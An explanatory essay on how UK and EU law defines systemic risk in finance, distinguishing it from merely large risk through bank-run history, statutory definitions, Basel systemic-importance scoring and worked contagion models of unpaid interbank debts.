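# Systemic risk in UK and EU regulation, and how it differs from risk that is merely large

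## Where the idea of systemic risk comes from

Systemic risk is a risk to the working of a whole system, or a significant part of it. The idea developed in banking, where economists and central bankers used it to mean the danger that one failure would cause others. UK and EU legislators have since applied it to the technology companies that supply banks, and the EU has also applied it to online platforms and the most capable artificial intelligence models.

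In one imaginary case, a large bank loses £10 billion on bad loans for office buildings. Its shareholders lose everything, some of its bondholders lose money, and its customers open accounts elsewhere. In another, a much smaller bank loses £1 billion that it had borrowed from other banks. Some of those lenders have too little capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) to cover the shortfall, so they default on their own debts, which puts the banks that lent to them in trouble too.

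In both cases the bad lending is the *shock*, the event that starts the trouble. Only the smaller bank sets off *contagion*, the passing of a failure from one firm to another through a link between them. Firms with no link between them can also fail together if they have a *common dependency*, such as the same payment network or piece of software. *Amplification* is any process that makes the final loss larger than the shock, as when banks short of cash sell assets quickly and the falling price weakens every other holder of those assets. Much also depends on *substitutability*, which is how easily users can switch to another provider. The large bank's customers could move to other banks. If it had been the only bank able to process the country's card payments, its closure would have stopped shops from trading, whatever the size of its losses.

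A *large-scale risk* is a risk of great total harm, whether or not the harm spreads. Many risks are both large-scale and systemic, which is one reason people use the terms interchangeably. *Systemic Risk in Financial Services* (Besar, Booth and colleagues, 2009), a paper for the UK actuarial profession, argued against doing so, because a regulator who equates "systemic" with "very large" cannot tell which remedy fits. In the paper's account, systemic risk damages the networks through which firms and households deal with each other, such as payment systems and markets for short-term loans. The paper also conceded that a big enough shock, such as a global epidemic, would break those networks by itself. The two kinds of risk are therefore distinct, but the distinction is less clear for extreme shocks.

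### Bank runs and unfinished payments

The oldest example is the bank run. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps a small part as cash, often less than five per cent. If enough depositors ask for their money on the same day, even a bank with good loans cannot pay, and other banks that hold deposits with it or have lent to it may then be unable to pay either. Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, puts American bank failures between 1930 and 1933 at about two thousand a year. Economists still dispute how many of them were contagious. Gary Richardson, whom Schwarcz cites, attributes between a third and a half to contagion and chains of illiquidity, while Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason argue that most of the banks failed because of their own weaknesses. A wave of failures does not prove contagion, since banks that all lend to farmers will fail together when farm prices collapse.

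A different channel appeared in 1974, when the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt at the end of the German working day. Other banks had already paid it the German marks they owed on currency trades, but did not receive the dollars that Herstatt was due to pay in New York some hours later. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, point out that no other bank failed as a result, and they blame the losses mainly on the hour at which the authorities acted. But in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000), Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the central banks' own bank, traced the beginning of co-operation between national bank supervisors to the episode.

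By the late 1980s currency trading had grown so much that banks wanted to settle by netting. If bank A owes bank B £100 million and B owes A £90 million, netting replaces the two payments with one of £10 million. A committee of central bankers under Alexandre Lamfalussy studied the consequences. The Bank for International Settlements published its findings in 1990 as the *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes*, usually called the Lamfalussy report. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) treat the report as the point at which systemic risk entered policy. The committee defined the term narrowly, as the risk that one institution's illiquidity or failure leaves it unable to pay on time and so leads to the illiquidity or failure of others.

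On that definition, netting can both reduce systemic risk and add to it. When many banks net through a central counterparty, which stands between all buyers and sellers, the value of their payments can fall by 80 per cent or more. Their combined exposure to a default may fall by a similar proportion, though each bank's potential loss depends on how the system shares out losses. These reductions last only if courts uphold the netting. If a liquidator could enforce a failed bank's profitable contracts and repudiate the rest, the full exposures would return just as the bank failed. The committee also saw that a central counterparty concentrates risk, and that loss-sharing rules could make a bank pay for the failure of a firm it had never traded with. In the terms used above, multilateral netting reduces contagion between pairs of banks but creates a common dependency.

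Eight years later, the EU dealt with the legal half of the problem in *Directive 98/26/EC* (1998), the Settlement Finality Directive, which refers to the Lamfalussy report in its first recital. Under Article 3, a payment order that entered the system before insolvency proceedings opened is binding, even against the insolvent sender's creditors, and the netting cannot be unwound. Under Article 5, nobody may revoke an order after the moment set by the system's rules. Article 7 prevents insolvency proceedings from affecting the system retroactively. These provisions protect the payment system when a bank fails, but do not prevent the failure. The directive also allowed governments to include some smaller arrangements "on grounds of systemic risk", a phrase it did not define.

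### What the scholars' definitions add

Kaufman and Scott supply the most general definition. For Kaufman and Scott, systemic risk is the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". In banking the sign of it is that many banks fail close together. This fixes the level at which to look for harm, but it leaves the cause open, and they found writers using the term for three different processes:

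- In a *big shock*, one event such as a collapse in property prices hits most of the economy at nearly the same time.
- In a *chain reaction*, bank A defaults on bank B, B's loss exceeds its capital, and B defaults on bank C. Only A need have suffered the original shock. The chain stops at the first bank with enough capital to absorb what reaches it.
- In a *reassessment*, one bank's failure makes creditors look again at every bank that resembles it. Sorting the sound from the unsound takes time, and until they have done so creditors pull their money from all of them.

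Kaufman and Scott judged that reassessments happen more often than chain reactions. They found that in American banking history, trouble spread almost only to banks with similar exposures, and they found little evidence that it caused solvent banks to fail.

The best-known wording for the chain reaction also comes from Kaufman (1996), whose *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation* described the probability of cumulative losses from an event that starts "a series of successive losses along a chain" of institutions or markets. Schwarcz quotes this wording, and later writers, including Hacker and colleagues, have credited it to him. Schwarcz himself objected that existing definitions disagreed about what triggers the chain and what counts as the damage. He instead defined systemic risk as the risk that a shock, such as the failure of a market or institution, triggers either a chain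 of further failures or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, making capital more expensive or harder to get.

Kaufman's definition already included markets in the chain of losses, but Schwarcz gave them more weight because companies were raising more money by selling bonds and less by borrowing from banks. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that nearly defaulted in 1998. The Federal Reserve brokered a settlement of its debts, fearing that its trading partners would all sell at once and that some credit markets would stop working. Unlike Kaufman's definition, Schwarcz's requires an effect outside the financial sector, with capital becoming more expensive or scarce for ordinary businesses. A chain of losses that left companies able to borrow as before would not qualify. Schwarcz also warned against using "systemic" after the event as a political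 label for any large failure, and he distinguished systemic risk from *systematic* risk, the ordinary market movements that no investor can diversify away.

The general definition and the chain definitions differ in how well they cover a shared dependency. Suppose a hundred banks use one supplier and it goes down. The banking system may well stop working, which is enough to meet Kaufman and Scott's general definition, but no bank has passed a loss to another. The chain definitions fit this case awkwardly at best, though for technology suppliers and AI models it is probably more important than a chain of losses.

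### Why firms protect themselves and not the system

A bank deciding how much risk to take weighs its own possible losses, but has much less reason to weigh the losses its failure would cause others. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an *externality*, and Schwarcz bases the case for regulation on this idea. Each bank keeps the profit from borrowing more or holding less cash, while everybody shares the cost of a more fragile system. Similarly, each herder on a common pasture gains by adding an animal until the grass is gone. An agreement among the banks would probably not solve this problem, because people who never dealt in the market also lose their jobs in a financial collapse, and the banks would have no reason to count that harm. Crises are also rare, and people tend to discount rare events.

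Kaufman and Scott thought that markets had already priced in much, and perhaps all, of this externality. Banks know that other banks can fail, so they charge risky banks more, ask for collateral and limit how much they lend to any one bank. Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984 when nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The government protected every creditor, but congressional staff worked out what would have happened otherwise. They found that 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, and none would have if creditors had lost ten cents.

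This is good evidence about direct loans between banks, but weaker evidence about other sources of systemic risk, because comparing direct losses with capital leaves out depositors who run and assets that banks sell in a panic. A lender's precautions also protect only the lender, and nobody in the chain charges the borrower for harm to others, such as a shop that can no longer get credit.

Kaufman and Scott argue more convincingly that governments can make matters worse. If banks expect a rescue, they have less reason to be careful about their borrowers' finances or their own, which economists call *moral hazard*. In 1990, the Bank for International Settlements committee had the same worry about netting systems so large that their users might assume the central banks would step in.

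### Supervising the firm and supervising the system

If each bank neglects the harm it could pass on, a supervisor who examines the banks one at a time can overlook it too. *Microprudential* supervision aims to keep each firm sound, and *macroprudential* supervision aims to keep the whole system stable. Clement (2010), in *The term "macroprudential"*, found the second word in the minutes of an international committee of bank supervisors from June 1979, when the worry was lending to developing countries. That October, the Bank of England explained in a paper that the growth of each bank's lending might look sustainable when the growth of total lending was not. In April 1980, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries cut a reference to the macroprudential view from their draft public statement, because some of them thought it would suggest that supervisors had been doing inadequate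 work.

The modern version of the distinction comes from a speech Crockett gave in 2000. A microprudential supervisor treats the overall level of risk in the market as given, while a macroprudential supervisor treats it as partly the result of what firms do. When markets worsen, it is prudent for one bank to cut its lending and sell assets, but if all banks do this, prices fall, credit becomes scarce and the banks may end up less safe than before. Clement recounts that two kinds of policy followed from this. Banks should build up reserves in good years and be free to run them down in bad ones, and the firms whose failure would do most damage to the rest should meet stricter standards.

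Few people outside central banks paid much attention to systemic risk until the financial crisis of 2008. According to Besar and colleagues, banks had come to depend on short-term borrowing and were all exposed to property prices. When that borrowing dried up and property prices fell, credit contracted sharply. Payment and settlement systems, which had been the worry in 1990, kept working. In *Financial stability at the Bank of England*, Bennett, Coppins and colleagues at the Bank (2024) write that policymakers had concentrated on individual firms and unwittingly let system-wide risks grow. They estimate the permanent cost of a crisis on that scale at around £24,000 for each person in the UK.

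### The authorities, and two terms from AI

The UK now divides the work between two bodies within the Bank of England. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) identifies and monitors systemic risks to the UK financial system and acts to remove or reduce them. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises individual banks and insurers but, as Bennett and colleagues explain, does not aim to prevent every failure. This approach makes sense only if some firms can fail without causing the wider system to fail.

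In the EU, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the financial system for systemic risk and issues warnings and recommendations. The three European Supervisory Authorities, one each for banking, for insurance and occupational pensions, and for securities markets, draft detailed technical rules and work to make national supervisors apply EU law consistently. The AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and oversees providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

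A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many kinds of task, such as drafting text, writing software and answering questions, and that other companies can build into their own products. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear.

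## How UK and EU financial law defines systemic risk

The laws governing the FPC and the ESRB both define systemic risk by what it threatens, which is the working of the financial system and, in the EU version, the economy that relies on it. Neither definition mentions contagion, so reading "systemic" as "contagious" is an interpretation that has to be supported by other provisions and by how supervisors work.

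### The 2009 guidance

The EU wording goes back to April 2009, when the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which co-ordinates financial regulation across the G20, how an authority could tell whether a firm, market or financial instrument was systemically important. The IMF, the FSB and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) answered that October in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009).

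A survey of national authorities for the paper found that most G20 members had no formal definition. In practice, authorities treated something as systemic if its failure would cause widespread distress, "either as a direct impact or as a trigger for broader contagion". Some looked for this distress in the financial system, while others thought it had to reach the real economy, meaning the households and businesses that produce and buy goods and services.

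The guidance followed the second group's view, defining systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is "caused by an impairment of all or parts of the financial system" and could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy". A service counts as disrupted if people cannot get it for a time or if its cost rises sharply. The original shock may come from outside finance, but the disruption is systemic only if it significantly affects the real economy.

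Conversely, a loss can be enormous without being systemic. A footnote gives the example of a collapse in the price of an asset, which leaves its owners poorer. They then spend less, which can severely damage the economy. Under the guidance's definition, this is not a systemic event unless it disrupts some financial service, as it would if the falling price weakened banks so much that they cut their lending. None of the other texts discussed here distinguishes large-scale from systemic risk so plainly.

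### Article 2(c) of the ESRB Regulation

A year later the EU set up the ESRB through *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), whose recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) refer to the guidance. Article 2(c) defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". The internal market is the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between EU countries. The regulation also defines the financial system broadly, as all financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures.

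The article omits the guidance's condition about "impairment", though a version of it appears in recital 27 and in the rules for the European Supervisory Authorities. Article 22 of one authority's founding regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *General provisions on systemic risk*, adopts the ESRB definition and then requires the authority to address disruptions that meet the two conditions of 2009. Leaving the condition out of the article probably makes little practical difference, since it is hard to imagine a serious disruption in the financial system that impairs no part of it.

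The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2176* (2019) replaced Article 2(c) with the wording now in force, which requires serious consequences both for the functioning of the internal market and for the real economy of the whole EU or of a single member state. The 2010 text left it unclear whether a crisis confined to one country's economy could qualify. Such a crisis now can, but because the definition still joins the two conditions with "and", on a literal reading it must also harm the internal market. A banking collapse bad enough to damage a national economy would usually do so, because banks lend and borrow across borders.

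The amending regulation also widened the range of causes that the ESRB should consider. Its recitals refer to stability risks "regardless of their origin", including those from technological change. The amendment did not change Article 3, which sets out the ESRB's mission and refers to risks arising from developments within the financial system. Recitals help to interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. A failure at a software company would therefore fall most clearly within the mission once it began to disrupt financial firms.

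### Section 9C of the Bank of England Act

The *Financial Services Act 2012* added a shorter UK definition to the *Bank of England Act 1998*, in section 9C, which came into force in April 2013. It defines systemic risk as "a risk to the stability of the UK financial system", either "as a whole or of a significant part of that system", whether the risk arises in the UK or abroad. Unlike the EU text, section 9C does not require serious harm to the real economy, and its only threshold is how much of the financial system is at risk.

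Section 9C also lists sources of systemic risk to which the FPC should attend "in particular", so the list is not complete:

- *Structural features of financial markets*, such as connections between institutions. Contagion fits most naturally here.
- *The distribution of risk within the financial sector.* Forty strong banks could absorb £20 billion of mortgage losses that would ruin two weak ones.
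- *Unsustainable levels of leverage, debt or credit growth*, leverage being the use of borrowed money to hold assets. If households across the country have borrowed too much, a rise in interest rates can hurt every lender at once, even if the lenders have no dealings with each other.

The Act does not define stability. *Review of the analytical framework supporting financial policy*, a paper by Bush, Hüser and other Bank of England staff, explains that the FPC fills the gap through the Bank's published strategy. The 2023 version describes a stable system as one resilient enough to supply vital services to households and businesses "in a manner that absorbs rather than amplifies shocks". The UK's working definition therefore includes both the real economy and amplification, but the Bank wrote it and can revise it without going back to Parliament.

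| Text | What the risk threatens | How serious the harm must be | Must harm pass from firm to firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 guidance | Financial services and the real economy | Potentially serious for the real economy | No, a direct impact is enough |
| Article 2(c), 2010 | The financial system, the internal market and the real economy | Potentially serious for both the market and the economy | No |
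| Article 2(c), since 2019 | The same, but one member state's economy is enough | As in 2010 | No |
| Section 9C | The stability of the UK financial system | No stated level, but a significant part of the system must be at risk | No, though connections are a listed source |

### Whether a systemic risk has to spread

The ESRB Regulation and section 9C define systemic risk without requiring that problems spread from one institution to another. The Lamfalussy committee's 1990 definition did require this, and rules for large payment systems still use a definition of that kind.

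Contagion is neither necessary nor sufficient for systemic risk under UK or EU law. If ten small brokers defaulted on one another in turn and their customers moved to other brokers within the week, that would be contagion, but it would do no serious harm to the economy and would barely affect a significant part of the financial system. A week-long fault in the country's main payment network would involve no contagion between banks, but wages would go unpaid, and both laws would treat a serious threat of such a fault as systemic.

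There are still good arguments for treating contagion as central. Section 9C mentions connections in the first source it lists, and the ESRB Regulation's recitals refer to the "contagion risk of financial crises". The economic case for this kind of regulation also rests on the harm that a firm's failure does to others. Similarly, according to Bush and colleagues, the Bank looks for vulnerabilities in the financial system and how they could transmit a shock to the real economy. Hacker and colleagues go further, describing systemic risk in finance as cascading failures that destabilise the whole system.

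The legal texts cover more than contagion from a single large institution. The 2009 guidance accepted direct impact as an alternative to contagion, and noted that a group of small institutions can matter as much as one large institution if they all get into difficulty together. When the UK government consulted on the FPC's powers in September 2012, it similarly said that firms' combined activities can create risks to the whole system even if each firm seems sound.

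The UK and EU texts each require a threat that extends beyond the firm first hit. In the UK, it must extend to a significant part of the financial system, and in the EU, to the wider economy. The harm can reach that far through a chain of defaults, a common dependency or similar bets that fail together. The wording does not exclude risks that do not cascade, so anyone who wants to exclude them would have to argue from the purpose of the regime.

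### How the Basel Committee scores a bank

A supervisor cannot work out how much capital a particular bank should hold from a definition of systemic risk alone. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) explain in *The systemic importance of financial institutions* that authorities have to set their tools with the whole system in mind but apply them to one institution at a time, so they need a way to divide the system's risk among its members.

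The 2009 guidance set out three criteria for judging an institution's importance. Size and lack of substitutes determine the direct impact of a failure, and interconnectedness determines the indirect impact. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common standards for internationally active banks, added cross-border activity and complexity and turned the list into a score. Its rules, *Global systemically important banks*, give each of the five categories a weight of 20 per cent. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail, so a reckless bank and a prudent one with the same business get the same score.

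For each indicator in a category, the Basel Committee divides a bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks, including the world's 75 largest, and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3 per cent of the total scores 300 basis points. The Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the sample's total exposures, the measure of size, as €112,282 billion at the end of 2024.

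The table compares two imaginary banks. Bank A is a domestic lender with exposures of €2,246 billion, 2 per cent of the total, which gives it 200 points for size. Its claims on other countries are €53 billion out of €26,525 billion, and its liabilities to them are €44 billion out of €21,778 billion. Each share is about 0.2 per cent, so Bank A scores 20 for cross-border activity. Bank B has a quarter of Bank A's exposures, but it looks after securities for investors and handles payments for other banks. It has 18 per cent of the sample's assets in custody, 8 per cent of the payments, and 1 per cent each of underwriting and trading. Custody and payments each count for a third of the substitutability category, and underwriting and trading for a sixth each, so Bank B scores 900 in that category. The other figures in the table are assumed.

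| Category | What the Committee measures | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 200 | 50 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 20 | 120 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial institutions; securities issued | 100 | 100 |
| Substitutability | Custody, payments, underwriting, trading volume | 60 | 900, cut to 500 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | 20 | 80 |
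| **Average** | | **80** | **170** |

The cut-off for systemic importance is 130. Bank A falls below it. Bank B, although smaller, counts as systemically important and goes into the Committee's lowest band, or bucket, so it must hold extra capital equal to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets.

Bank B would have scored 250, enough for the next bucket and a buffer of 1.5 per cent, if the Committee did not cap the substitutability category at 500 points. It introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that the category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, custody or underwriting. The cap therefore gives less weight to the feature that makes a bank like this one hard to replace. The Committee has said it will look for another way to measure substitutability so that it can remove the cap.

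A bank's place on the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) list of global systemically important banks does not depend on size alone. Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reported that the FSB's list of November 2026 contains 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the highest occupied bucket. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), which prints the whole list, puts Industrial and Commercial Bank of China one bucket lower. Yet the Chinese bank has $7.65 trillion in assets and JPMorgan $4.42 trillion, according to Finance.ua's *Найбільші банки світу у 2026 році* (2026). China Merchants Bank, with $1.87 trillion, is not on the list, while Goldman Sachs, with slightly less, is in the second bucket. State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, two large custodians, are on the list although neither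 is among the world's thirty largest banks by assets.

Size affects a bank's score beyond the 20 per cent weight it is given, because almost every indicator measures a volume of business. A bank that doubled all its activities while its rivals did not grow would nearly double its score.

The method also measures contagion only roughly. It records how much a bank owes to other financial institutions, but not which ones or whether they could bear the loss. The 2009 guidance warned that indicators capture the strength of such links poorly. Scoring banks separately also misses the clusters that the guidance described. For example, if fifty regional lenders each scored 10 and had all lent against the same kind of office building, none would come near the cut-off, although their combined score of 500 would match that of one of the highest-scoring banks in the world.

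### Are the definitions too vague?

These definitions arguably exclude very little. Under Article 2(c), all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree". Section 9C does not define stability or specify how large a part of the system counts as significant. An authority could call almost anything systemic, the political use of the word that Schwarcz warned against, or it could overlook a growing danger and say that the threshold had not been met. Writing about digital regulation, Hacker and colleagues object to treating systemic risk as something people know when they see it, because a concept that loose gives little practical guidance. The legal definitions in finance are open to the same objection.

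In a paper by Bank of England staff, Bush and colleagues acknowledge that the Financial Policy Committee's objectives "leave broad room for interpretation", which could make it harder for the committee to judge the scale of a threat or its own performance. They contrast this with monetary policy, where economists broadly accept that a central bank should keep inflation close to its target and output close to the economy's capacity; financial stability has no comparable pair of numbers.

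They do not see the breadth as a defect, because the financial system can fail in so many ways, and experience supports them. The FPC first concentrated on banks, but in 2022 the trouble came from liability-driven investment funds, which pension schemes use to match their assets to the pensions they owe. The committee was able to make recommendations to the Pensions Regulator the following year. A definition based on the bank failures of 2008 might have excluded those funds.

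The 2009 guidance gave two further reasons for avoiding a fixed threshold. First, an institution that could fail without harming others in a good year may bring them down in a bad one, when creditors are nervous. Partly for this reason, six countries declined even to rank the factors that make an institution systemic, according to the FSB's background paper to the *Guidance* (2009). Second, firms would adjust their business to fall on whichever side of a published threshold suited them. The Basel Committee later published a threshold, but it allows supervisors to override the score in exceptional cases if they can document their reasons.

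If the definition itself does not constrain the authorities, something else has to. In the UK, much of the work falls to the duties that Parliament attached to the FPC's powers:

- The committee can give binding directions to the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, but only on measures that the Treasury has prescribed. Both Houses of Parliament must normally approve the Treasury's order first.
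- It must prepare an explanation of each direction, with an estimate of costs and benefits unless it considers an estimate impracticable, and review the direction every twelve months.
- It can attach a duty to comply or explain to its recommendations to the two regulators.
- The Bank must publish a record of each meeting within six weeks, including any decision to take no action.
- The Treasury must send the committee recommendations about its stability objective at least once a year, and the committee must give reasons if it does not intend to follow them.

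Section 9C does not authorise the committee to act in ways it thinks would significantly damage the financial sector's contribution to economic growth.

The ESRB has weaker powers and correspondingly lighter constraints. It can only warn and recommend, and its board needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation. The recipients must act on it or justify their inaction. The ESRB must also work with the European Supervisory Authorities to develop a common set of indicators, known as the risk dashboard. The legal scholar Palumbo, cited by Hacker and colleagues, contrasts the relatively explicit mandates and indicators in finance with what EU digital law provides.

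This reply is most persuasive on the treatment of individual firms. The FPC may not issue a direction aimed at a named firm, and the ESRB addresses public authorities. When a bank must hold more capital because it is systemically important to the world economy, the requirement is based on a score. The Basel Committee publishes the score's inputs and thresholds, so an outsider can check most of the arithmetic. The open definition therefore sets the scope of a public body's work, while the costs to a particular firm depend on narrower rules.

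The reply is less convincing about risks that an authority fails to notice. The FPC must record a decision not to act, but it has no decision to record if nobody raises the danger at a meeting. The FPC also judges for itself whether a measure would harm growth and whether it is practicable to estimate the costs. The indicators are most developed for large banks, and Bush and colleagues acknowledge that the Bank has a weaker understanding of other financial firms' weaknesses and their effects on the real economy. They propose a dashboard covering the whole system and a more precise account of which vital services would have to fail, and how badly, for the FPC to have missed its objective.

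## Why a large loss and a spreading loss behave differently

A chain of defaults and a common dependency can both threaten a whole financial system, but their losses add up differently. Small models with invented figures show this better than history does, because in a model we can change only the links between firms.

### A hundred firms and one supplier

Suppose each of a hundred firms has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. In one version, the firms fail independently of each other. In the other, they all run on one supplier's software. The supplier has a 1 per cent chance of going down that year, and all hundred firms fail if it does. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year in both versions, and a supervisor who examined any single firm would find the same 1 per cent risk.

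| | Independent firms | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of more than ten failures | About 6 in a billion | 1% |
| Chance that all hundred fail | Effectively zero | 1% |

If the firms fail independently, the chance of exactly eleven failures is the number of ways to choose eleven firms out of a hundred (about 142 trillion) multiplied by 0.01¹¹ × 0.99⁸⁹, or 5.8 in a billion. Twelve or more failures add another 0.5 in a billion. The shared supplier makes a year with more than ten failures about 1.6 million times as likely.

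Anyone comparing the two industries on past failures would mistakenly judge the one with the shared supplier to be safer, until that supplier failed. Its firms go 99 years out of a hundred without a failure, while the independent firms have at least one failure in 63 years out of a hundred.

If every failure cost £1 million whatever happened to the other firms, the expected cost would be £1 million a year in both versions. The difference comes from substitutability. Suppose that rivals outside the group can take on the customers of only ten failed firms. When the shared supplier fails, the customers of ninety firms are left without a provider, which averages out to the customers of 0.9 firms a year. If the firms are independent, customers are almost never left without a provider, and the average is about seven billionths of one firm's customers a year.

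If a second supplier takes over fifty of the hundred firms and the two suppliers fail independently, the chance that all the firms fail drops to 0.01 per cent, but the chance that more than ten fail roughly doubles, to 1.99 per cent, because either supplier's failure would now be enough. With ten suppliers serving ten firms each, more than ten firms would fail only if at least two suppliers failed in the same year, and the chance of that is 0.43 per cent. Diversification therefore works here only if each group is small enough for the rest of the market to cover and the suppliers do not themselves depend on the same thing.

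The example contains a common dependency and no contagion at all.

### A chain of unpaid debts

For contagion through debts, most researchers start from a model that the economists Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published in 2001. Glasserman and Young (2015), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, a survey of the field, describe it as the basis of much later work. Each bank in the model has assets outside the banking system, such as mortgages, and may also have claims on other banks. When its debts fall due, it pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

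*pᵢ* = min( *dᵢ* , *eᵢ* + Σⱼ *aⱼᵢ pⱼ* )

Here *pᵢ* is the amount bank *i* pays, *dᵢ* is the amount it owes, *eᵢ* is the value of its outside assets, and *aⱼᵢ* is the share of bank *j*'s debts that *j* owes to *i*. The sum is everything bank *i* receives from other banks. The review *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) lists the rules behind the formula. No bank pays more than it has, no bank keeps anything for its owners until it has paid its debts in full, and a bank that cannot pay in full pays its creditors in proportion to what it owes them.

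In an example with three banks, A holds loans worth 110 and owes 100 to B. B owes 100 to C, and C owes 100 to outsiders, such as its depositors. Then A's borrowers get into trouble, and its loans fall in value by 30, to 80.

If B and C each hold only 5 in other assets, all three banks default. A pays B 80. B then has 5 + 80 = 85, which it passes to C, and C has 5 + 85 = 90 to pay outsiders who are owed 100. If B and C each hold 40, only A defaults. B receives 80, adds 20 of its own money and pays C in full, so C loses nothing.

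The total loss is the original 30 in both cases. With thin buffers, A's owners lose 10, the owners of B and C lose 5 each, and the outsiders lose 10. With thick buffers, A's owners lose 10 and B's owners lose 20. If default itself has no cost, the network affects only who bears the loss, even when three banks fail instead of one.

Glasserman and Young's measure of systemic loss instead adds up the shortfall on every claim, including those between banks. The chain with thin buffers then scores 30 + 20 + 15 + 10 = 75, and the chain with thick buffers scores 30 + 20 = 50. They argue that loans between banks have value in themselves, because banks use them to manage their cash and spread their risks. The total is a reasonable measure of disruption, but it overstates how much poorer the banks' owners and outside creditors have become, because it counts the same missing pound each time a bank fails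 to pass it on.

Default usually does have a cost. Lawyers and administrators need paying, creditors wait for their money, and a liquidator in a hurry sells assets cheaply. In 2013, Chris Rogers and Luitgard Veraart added these costs to the model. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (2017) sets out their rule, under which a bank that can pay in full bears no default costs, while a defaulting bank keeps only a fraction α of its outside assets and a fraction β of what other banks pay it. Setting both fractions to 80 per cent changes the chain as follows:

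1. A has 80 and pays 0.8 × 80 = 64.
2. With thin buffers, B has 5 + 64 = 69 and pays 0.8 × 69 = 55.2.
3. C has 5 + 55.2 = 60.2 and pays 0.8 × 60.2 = 48.2, so the outsiders lose 51.8.
4. With thick buffers, B has 40 + 64 = 104. It pays C in full and has 4 left.

| Who loses | Buffers of 5, no default costs | Buffers of 40, no default costs | Buffers of 5, 80% recovered | Buffers of 40, 80% recovered |
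|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's owners | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B's owners | 5 | 20 | 5 | 36 |
| C's owners | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Outsiders | 10 | 0 | 51.8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **30** | **30** | **71.8** | **46** |
| Banks in default | A, B, C | A | A, B, C | A |

The same shock now causes a total loss of about 72 with thin buffers and 46 with thick ones. Each further default now destroys real resources, so stopping the chain early reduces the total loss.

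The total loss can also jump after a small change in conditions. With thick buffers, B survives as long as defaulting banks recover at least 75 per cent of their assets. At exactly 75 per cent, A pays 60, which is just enough for B to survive, and the total loss is 50. If recovery falls slightly below 75 per cent, B also defaults and loses a quarter of its own assets, which raises the total loss to about 75.

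These results depend a good deal on how large default costs are in practice. Glasserman and Young cite estimates for the 25 largest American bank failures in a sample from 1986 to 2007, in which legal and administrative costs ranged from 0.33 to 13.19 per cent of the bank's assets, with a median of 5.69 per cent. If default costs were at that median, the chain would lose about 44 with thin buffers and 35 with thick ones. The 20 per cent in the example is better seen as a disorderly failure, in which delays and selling assets at low prices add to the legal bills.

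#### Loops and more than one answer

If the debts form a chain, one can work out what each bank can pay by starting with A and working down. If they form a loop, what each bank can pay depends on what it receives from other banks in the loop, and ultimately on its own payment. In an example from Glasserman and Young, a bank, here called W, expects 160 from households and 100 from bank Z, and owes 250.

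The households then pay only 40. If Z paid in full, W would have 140, but W's default causes X, then Y and then Z to default, and Z can pay W only 91.5. W therefore has less than 140 and pays less than in the first calculation, so the payments must be calculated again. Eisenberg and Noe's procedure starts by assuming that everybody pays in full and repeats the calculation until the figures stop changing. In this example, Z's payment to W settles at 90.

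Under mild assumptions, there is only one consistent set of payments without default costs, but there can be more than one with them, as *Bailouts in Financial Networks* (2021) explains. Suppose that two banks owe each other 100 and each holds 10 of other assets. If both pay in full, each has 110 and can afford to pay. But if a defaulting bank can pay out only 80 per cent of its assets, payments of 40 are also consistent, because each bank then has 50, cannot pay 100, and pays 0.8 × 50 = 40. Modellers normally choose the solution with the highest payments, as *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* (2026) does in its application to banks with hidden losses. In practice, if each bank expects the other to default, both may pay only 40 even though both could have paid in full.

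### When each failure causes more

The chain stops at C because C owes nothing to another bank. For a system with no such end point, a simpler model only counts failures. If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, one initial failure leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*² more, and so on. For *R* below 1, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

| *R* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
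|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total failures | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

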